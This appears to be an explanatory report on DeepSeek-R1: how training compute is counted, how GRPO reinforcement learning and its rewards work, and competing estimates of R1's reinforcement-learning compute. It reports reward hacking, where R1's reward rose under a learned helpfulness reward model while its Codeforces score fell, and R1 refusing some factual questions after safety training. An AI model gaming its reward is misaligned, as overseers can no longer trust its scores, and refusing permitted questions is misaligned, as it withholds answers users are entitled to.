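# Reinforcement-learning compute and the reasoning gains of DeepSeek-R1

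## DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's o1 and how training compute is counted

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, often at great length. DeepSeek made it by further training its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. This extra training took a few percent of the time on GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) that DeepSeek had spent on the base model. Yet it brought R1 close to o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, in mathematics, coding and science.

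It is puzzling that so little extra computation improved reasoning so much. Researchers and regulators had grown used to judging models by their total training compute, and by that measure R1 is hardly bigger than V3.

### Three releases in four months

OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, to ChatGPT users. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI credited a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm that trained the model to make use of its chain of thought. It also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for thinking during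 the test. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor.

OpenAI withheld nearly everything an outsider would need to reproduce o1, including its parameter count, the amount of training text and the total compute for each stage. It also hid the raw chains of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to keep them usable for monitoring, and showed users a model-written summary instead. ARC Prize, which tested o1 on its puzzle benchmark for AI systems, inferred that OpenAI could now generate large numbers of synthetic chains of thought for training, and listed how OpenAI selected them as an open question.

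DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, as Verdict reported. On 26 December DeepSeek (2024) released V3, a general-purpose model without long reasoning, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it advertised as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Anyone could download R1's parameters under the permissive MIT licence, along with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek also published a technical report describing the method, which may have mattered more to researchers than the model. On 21 January the newsletter Interconnects wrote in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that the field had previously had no clear founding paper on reasoning models, only "potentially misleading blog posts".

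R1 has the same architecture as V3, and DeepSeek published V3's size and the amount of text it trained on, which is enough to calculate V3's training compute by hand. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for o1 without guessing at the inputs.

### What DeepSeek trained

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine which token it predicts next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from those before it, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

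All training after pretraining is post-training. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning, often with rewards from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. DeepSeek calls the pretrained model V3-Base and the assistant it made from that model through post-training V3. It also built R1 from V3-Base. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-AI team's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the pretraining text came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. It totaled 14.8 trillion tokens.

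V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, a small routing component sends each token to eight of 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and one further expert processes every token. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks computing in AI, calculated from the published dimensions that the routed experts hold about 653 billion parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of these, or about 20 billion, plus the roughly 18 billion parameters outside the routed experts. The total of roughly 38 billion is close to DeepSeek's figure. Different tokens go to different experts, so training updates all 671 billion parameters, but each routed expert is trained on only part of the text.

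### From parameters to FLOP

Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate it, one based on the hardware and how long it ran, and the other on the model's parameters. The European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI.

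The parameter route rests on a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process a token in the forward pass, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter, bringing the total to six. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) explains that this is because the algorithm has to compute two sets of gradients at every layer, one for the parameters and one for the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the error further back. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

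For V3 the calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 37 billion counts only active parameters, and using all 671 billion would give an answer eighteen times too high. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put that model's pretraining at several thousand petaflop/s-days, each 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. V3 took about 38,000.

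The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues dropped part of the cost of attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. That part grows with the length of the text, but it was small for the models and text lengths they studied. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a fuller count of about 250 billion operations per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the short formula. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the fuller count comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth more, and the dropped attention term is roughly the size of the gap. Such a difference hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred, and the short formula remains in use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies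 it to pretraining but counts reinforcement learning separately, because there the model also has to generate the text it learns from.

### GPU-hours, utilisation and dollars

DeepSeek reported V3's training compute in another unit, the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on this cluster, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, according to a passage of the company's report quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The pretraining figure fits with what DeepSeek later published about its hardware. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 273 billion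 tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or just under 2.7 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips.

Converting chip-hours to FLOP also requires the utilisation, which is the number of useful operations divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time. No large training run gets near 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Mixture-of-experts models have a lot of this idle time, and Epoch AI estimated how long communication would take for DeepSeek-V3. Each token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Over the whole run this adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes, enough to keep the cluster's network busy for more than eleven days. That figure covers only the traffic into the experts on the forward pass. With the return traffic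 and the backward pass included, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days the whole run lasted. DeepSeek avoided this delay by sending data while other calculations were running and by steering tokens towards experts located near one another.

Published figures for V3's utilisation differ mostly because they are percentages of different peak speeds. A chip does more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used a mixture of the two. Epoch AI arrived at about 23% by dividing by the 8-bit peak, which it took to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek divided by the 16-bit peak, just under 10¹⁵, and got 39% or 44%. The higher figure includes attention arithmetic between a token and the tokens after it, which the model doesn't use. The underlying speeds agree well. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 × 10¹² useful operations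 per second on each chip, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours gives almost exactly the same number.

Dollar cost is a less direct measure of training compute because it also depends on the price of GPU time. The widely cited figure of $5,576,000 for V3, repeated by InfoQ (2025), is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $3 an hour, it would be 50% higher for the same compute. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what renting the same hours would have cost. Epoch AI notes that figures of this type leave out experiments, salaries and overheads.

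FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars can change independently. Doubling utilisation halves the GPU-hours but leaves the FLOP unchanged. A newer chip does the same FLOP in fewer hours, though each hour may cost more. But FLOP and GPU-hours sometimes rise together. Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times V3's total. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for the Meta model, nearly ten times V3's 250 billion. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so the extra operations account for most of the difference in GPU-hours.

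In reinforcement learning, GPU-hours and FLOP can give different pictures of how much compute a run used. The model spends much of the run generating answers one token at a time, and Zhao and colleagues point out that memory speed tends to limit this process more than arithmetic speed does. An hour of generation can contain far fewer useful operations than an hour of pretraining, so "a few percent of V3's compute" can be a different amount depending on whether it is counted in GPU-hours or FLOP.

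### Why compute came to stand for capability

People count training compute because of pretraining scaling laws, equations that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between a thousand and a billion parameters and found that, when the compute budget is divided well between model size and text, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the remaining loss by about 11%, a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude.

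Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that existing models were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. The best use of Gopher's training compute would have been a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as many tokens. Chinchilla, trained to test this with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, outperformed Gopher. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to fifty times more compute. The errors grew as the gap widened, though it has not been in dispute that loss falls as compute increases.

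Models with lower loss also seemed to be more capable, although loss does not measure capability directly. In the GPT-3 paper, scores on many tasks, though not all, rose fairly smoothly as models grew across three orders of magnitude. Compute was also a convenient measure, because a developer knows it before training starts and an outsider can often estimate it from two published numbers.

EU rules also use training compute to classify models. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission regards training compute as the most appropriate measure for now. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. *European Commission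 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption with evidence of what the model can do. V3's pretraining used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

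## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from V3-Base. It trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, without example answers to imitate. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its chains of thought were difficult to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's answers to help train R1, the model it intended people to use. R1 went through two rounds of imitation and two of reinforcement learning.

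Skipping human-written example solutions was unusual. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's researchers argue that such solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, and that imitating them could keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

DeepSeek disclosed many of the training settings only later, in that supplement and in the January 2026 revision of its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The day after the original report came out, Interconnects complained that it gave no details of the training questions, the size of the rewards or the software.

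### One training step

In each training step, R1-Zero learns from 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. A rollout is one complete answer, including the chain of thought. The model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the 16 rollouts for a question differ, and on a moderately difficult question some will be right and some wrong.

A short template before each question describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with markers around each part. DeepSeek left out any advice about how to reason, such as an instruction to double-check, to see what the model would develop by itself. The template also solves a problem that Interconnects pointed out, which is that most base models ramble and never produce the token that ends an answer.

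Programs then check the rollouts. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores the 16 rollouts for each question relative to one another. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts that did better than the rest of their group more probable and those that did worse less probable.

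Generating text, checking it and updating the parameters put different demands on the hardware. DeepSeek runs the checking programs at the same time as other work, because they take a long time but don't need a model in GPU memory. After each phase that uses a model, it moves that model out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase. Other work has to wait for the longest rollouts to finish, so DeepSeek speeds up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead and verify them. It also keeps extra copies of the experts that receive the most tokens.

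DeepSeek generates 8,192 rollouts at a time, splits them at random into 16 batches of 512, and updates the model once on each batch. By the last batch, the model is learning from rollouts generated 15 updates earlier, which GRPO has to correct for.

### Scoring a rollout against its group

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The score it gives a rollout is the advantage:

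Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group (16 for R1-Zero), rᵢ is the reward for rollout i, "mean" is the group's average reward, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how much they differ.

If two of the four rollouts in a group are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other two are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the average squared difference is 0.25 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for a right rollout and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for a wrong one.

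If only one of the four rollouts is right, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed the case where every reward is 1 or 0. If k of a question's G rollouts are right, the standard deviation of their rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G. They proved that the update for the question equals this standard deviation times the difference between the average push towards its right answers and the average push towards its wrong ones. The multiplier is therefore largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts are right.

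If a model solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous, either all correct or all incorrect, with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. When the model solves a question one time in ten, 43% of groups of 8 are unanimous, compared with 19% of groups of 16. A model most needs to learn from hard questions, so a large group is worth the extra generation. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

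### The GRPO objective

Training changes the model's parameters to raise the value of this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ { min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ]

with ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q)

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the model with those parameters. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, hence the π.
- q is a question, and oᵢ is rollout i for that question. π_θ(oᵢ|q) is the probability that the current model would write exactly that rollout in reply to q.
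- π_old is the version of the model that generated the rollouts. The ratio ρᵢ is therefore above 1 if the rollout has become more probable since then, and below 1 if it has become less probable.
- Σᵢ adds up the terms for all G rollouts in a group, and E averages over questions and over the groups that π_old generates.
- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces ρᵢ with the nearer limit when it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. DeepSeek chooses ε in advance.
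- π_ref is the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that stays fixed for a while. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. GRPO estimates it as x − log x − 1, where x = π_ref(oᵢ|q) / π_θ(oᵢ|q), which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.
- β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance.

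In the group of four, all the ratios are 1 just after generation. Ignoring the penalty, the group contributes (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0. Suppose an update makes each correct rollout 10% more probable and each incorrect one 10% less probable. The group then contributes (1.1 + 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9) / 4 = 0.1, so the objective rises.

The "min" and "clip" terms keep one small sample of answers from changing the model too much. If ε is 0.2, making a correct rollout more probable stops increasing the objective once the rollout is 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote it, and making a wrong one less probable stops increasing the objective once its probability has dropped to 0.8 times the original.

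*DeepSeekMath* states the same objective token by token. Each token has its own ratio but carries the advantage of the whole rollout, so training reinforces every token in a right answer, including those of a false start that the model later corrected. The objective also averages over the tokens in the rollout, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias accounts for part of the growth in answer length during this kind of training, although the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

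### Why GRPO needs no value model

GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that developers widely used for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO has the same ratio and clipping, but it calculates the advantage differently. It trains a second model, the value model, to read an unfinished answer and predict the reward the finished answer will earn. The advantage then measures how much better the answer turned out than the value model predicted. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average reward.

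A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so using one with V3 would have required training a second model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three sets of parameters held in memory for PPO (the model in training, the reference model and the value model) and two for GRPO. If the copies are the same size, GRPO needs about a third less memory for parameters.

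The value model's task is also very difficult in this setting because it has to predict the outcome at every token, but its only training signal is whether the final answer was right. DeepSeek's researchers add that long chains of thought make this even harder, because the reasoning model often revises its earlier steps. An unfinished answer that looks wrong may still lead to a correct one.

PPO may also discourage long reasoning, because it subtracts a small penalty from the reward at each token for diverging from the reference model. These penalties accumulate, so a longer answer tends to lose more reward. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

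The evidence that GRPO trains better models than PPO is weak. DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics, using its own 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a parameter called λ was at its usual setting of 0.95, but came close when λ was 1.0. This parameter controls how much the advantage depends on the value model's intermediate predictions. It depends on them least at 1.0, so PPO did best when it behaved most like GRPO. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a small test with a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, in which PPO reached a reward of 0.5665 after 250 steps and GRPO reached 0.5747. DeepSeek gained mainly lower computing costs and less tuning from GRPO. Interconnects similarly wrote that many such details of the algorithm are interchangeable and that the rewards and the training questions matter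 most.

### Rewards that a program can check

R1-Zero's reward has two main parts, an accuracy reward for getting the right answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither depends on whether the reasoning is sound, so a right answer reached by a bad argument earns the same accuracy reward as one reached by a sound argument.

This approach only works for questions with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it's difficult to determine whether they are correct. The supplement lists these training questions:

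| Kind of question | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests run on the code |
| Science | 22,000, nearly half in chemistry | Correct choice among four to eight options |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of a choice or number |
| General requests (R1 only) | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Learned reward models |

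DeepSeek had earlier used learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, for reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model built from the 7-billion-parameter base model scored the sampled answers, and DeepSeek also tried retraining it as the main model improved. DeepSeek dropped learned reward models for R1-Zero because its researchers found that, in large-scale reinforcement learning, they were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required more compute and complicated the process.

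DeepSeek also tried and abandoned scoring the individual steps of a solution. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct, and it reports that using a learned model to score steps inevitably led to reward hacking as well. DeepSeek also tried, without success, a tree search like the one Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. It split answers into parts and searched over possible continuations, but text allows far more continuations than a board game does. The search also depended on a value model, which was hard to train for the same reasons as in PPO.

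R1's later training used learned reward models because no program can check whether a letter or a story is good. To judge such answers, DeepSeek prompts a model to write its own answer first, compare two other answers with it, and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better.

DeepSeek observed reward hacking when it trained with its helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the model's success rate fell on a separate test with checkable answers, made up of programming contest problems from Codeforces. DeepSeek concluded that rewards were robust against hacking when they came from fixed rules or from a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. It found the comparison reliable for answers of a phrase or a sentence but much less so for long or open-ended writing.

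### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each. It generated the rollouts, about 5.3 million in total, in 650 rounds of 8,192. By comparison, Interconnects reported that its author's team at the research institute Ai2 normally ran hundreds of steps in its Tülu 3 project, and about 50 for its largest models.

DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the cap to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200 steps, about a fifth of the run. A rollout that hits the cap before it reaches a final answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the cap limits how long the model can usefully think. The cap for *DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, was 1,024 tokens.

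How often R1-Zero saw each question is harder to establish. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training as 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats, so 1.6 passes would mean a set of about 208,000. The supplement lists only 80,000 to 90,000 questions with checkable answers, which would mean about four passes, so one of the figures must be based on a different count.

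DeepSeek also ran the same method on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same 32 questions and 16 rollouts a step. For this run, it set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, to 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Both choices let the model move further from where it began, which it can do over thousands of steps. A strong penalty tied to the starting point would pull it back towards the base model.

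### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. In the first, which it calls the cold start, it created examples for the model to imitate. It collected several thousand varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. It kept only answers that were readable and reached the correct result, discarding those that were repetitive or mixed languages. V3 then tidied up the reasoning, translated stray passages into the language of the question and added a clear solution after the reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and the annotators checked the model's versions.

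For the programming examples, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Neither site publishes its tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that caught errors in incorrect submissions. DeepSeek also added very simple sums with short solutions, so that the model would not reason at length about questions like 1 + 1.

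DeepSeek says its motive for the cold start was largely commercial, because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to use "we" or avoid the first person. The researchers acknowledge that this style comes from their own engineering and may lead people to trust the model more than they should. Fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start examples also had a technical purpose, because it let R1 avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning from a raw base model.

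DeepSeek next trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, much as it had trained R1-Zero, until the results stopped improving. It added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. V3-Base had trained mostly on Chinese and English, and without this reward the model tended to mix them. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model over about 5,000 steps, the mixing grew steadily worse without the reward, while the language stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this small loss to make the reasoning readable.

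DeepSeek set ε, the clipping limit, to 10 in this stage, so the ratio of probabilities was clipped to between −9 and 11. Because the ratio can't be negative, only the upper limit has any effect. Clipping no longer limits how much less probable the model can make wrong answers, and it limits the reinforcement of right answers only after their probability has risen elevenfold.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to produce a much larger set of examples by rejection sampling, generating several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. It could now include questions that fixed rules can't check, because V3 compared the answers with known correct ones. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The final set had 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming and 177,812 general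 ones, such as writing and factual questions. The general examples came partly from V3's own fine-tuning data, and for some of them V3 wrote a chain of thought to go before the answer. Examples in the whole set averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, equivalent to 0.03% of the tokens V3-Base saw in pretraining.

DeepSeek used these examples to fine-tune the original V3-Base rather than the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning, so only that model's written output carried over to the final R1. This stage extended R1's abilities beyond problems with checkable answers, since imitation works for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. It helped less with long conversations because nearly all the examples had only one question and one answer. DeepSeek used the same set to train the six smaller models it released with R1.

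The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, to make R1 more helpful and less harmful while continuing to improve its reasoning. Rewards for reasoning questions still came from fixed rules. For general requests, DeepSeek used its two learned reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well. According to the revised report, DeepSeek brought in the general requests and learned rewards only for the last 400 steps, to limit the reward hacking it had seen with the helpfulness model. After the safety training, R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributed mainly to R1 refusing to answer some of the questions.

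## How much compute R1's reinforcement learning used

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the model's reinforcement learning had used. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated it at about 20% of the FLOP in V3's pretraining. In September, DeepSeek published a figure in GPU-hours that comes to about 5.5% of V3's pretraining GPU-hours. Applying Epoch AI's formula to the settings DeepSeek has since disclosed gives well under 1% of V3's pretraining FLOP.

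The 20% figure is based on a wrong guess about the number of rollouts. The other two figures can both be right, because an hour of R1's reinforcement learning involved far less useful arithmetic than an hour of pretraining.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI counted operations, using a variant of the pretraining formula:

FLOP ≈ steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × active parameters × 8

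In pretraining the last factor is 6, of which the forward pass accounts for 2. Epoch AI raised it to 8 because of how V3 handles attention. To save memory, V3 stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, and it does extra arithmetic each time it uses that record. This extra arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Attention takes roughly as much arithmetic as the rest of the forward pass after about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI therefore assigned 4 of the 8 to generating tokens and 4 to the backward pass.

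DeepSeek's original report included graphs of the training run, and Epoch AI inferred from them that R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps on rollouts averaging about 4,000 tokens. The report did not give the number of questions in a step or the number of rollouts for each question. Epoch AI borrowed these from *DeepSeekMath*, taking them to be 1,024 and 64:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

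2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

With its own rounding, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain V3. If the chips were as efficient as in pretraining, this would have taken about 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI checked the $1 million estimate against the length of the run and DeepSeek's prices. Rollouts in the same step can run in parallel, so the model had to generate only 8,000 × 4,000, or 32 million, tokens one after another. DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second, and at that speed the run would take seven to eight days, which seemed reasonable. DeepSeek's normal price for V3's output was $1.10 per million tokens, so 2 trillion tokens would cost at most $2.2 million, or $600,000 at the discounted price of the time.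 Both checks made $1 million look plausible, but neither tested the weakest input, the number of rollouts per step, because the time check doesn't depend on it and the price check started from the same 2 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI said the batch size was its biggest source of uncertainty. It thought 512 questions per step was quite plausible, which would halve the estimate. It also considered doubling the estimate to cover the second large round of reinforcement learning, which produced R1 itself. It settled on about $1 million for everything after V3 and thought this figure was equally likely to be too high or too low.

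Epoch AI's later article *How far can reasoning models scale* repeated the estimate's figures of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 20% and $1 million without the caveats, and used them as a possible baseline for o1.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published its costs in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper of September 2025. The company counted hours on Nvidia's H800, the chip it had also used for V3, and priced each hour at $2.

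| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours follow from the size of the cluster. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 64 × 8 chips, or 512, for about 198 hours, which makes 101,376 GPU-hours. It trained R1 on the same number of chips for roughly 80 hours, which makes 40,960. (DeepSeek also describes this period as "about 4 days". Four full days would be 96 hours and would add about 8,000 GPU-hours, but the table matches the 80.)

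The total is 5.5% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours that V3's pretraining took, and R1-Zero alone is 3.8%. But the total is 29 times the 5,000 GPU-hours used for V3's post-training, which The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* called "mere".

DeepSeek does not report how R1's 41,000 GPU-hours were divided among its training stages. R1-Zero's steps averaged about 69 seconds, and at that pace 80 hours of running time would cover about 4,200 steps. The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 steps, which would leave at most about 2,500 for the earlier round of reinforcement learning. The true number could be quite different if R1's rollouts were longer or shorter than R1-Zero's.

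Press coverage contained two mistakes. Some accounts put the cluster at 648 chips, apparently because they dropped the asterisk from DeepSeek's "64*8". A Reuters story that CTV News ran as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* correctly gave 512 chips but said that R1 had trained for "a total of 80 hours". Those 80 hours cover only the last part of the work, after R1-Zero's 198 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, 512 chips running for 80 hours would cost about $82,000, not the $294,000 in the headline.

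The same story reported that US officials doubted some of DeepSeek's statements about its chips. They had told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of the more powerful H100, which US export controls bar Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used H800s it had acquired lawfully. The dispute matters little for the arithmetic here, because an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100. The number of hours is also high, rather than suspiciously low, for the amount of text that R1-Zero generated.

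### Repeating the sum with the disclosed settings

The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings that Epoch AI had to guess. The right-hand column below shows this report's own calculation, which uses those settings in Epoch AI's formula.

| Input or result | Epoch AI, January 2025 | With DeepSeek's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
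| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in the whole run | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² |
| Share of V3's pretraining FLOP | about 20% | 0.2% to 0.4% |

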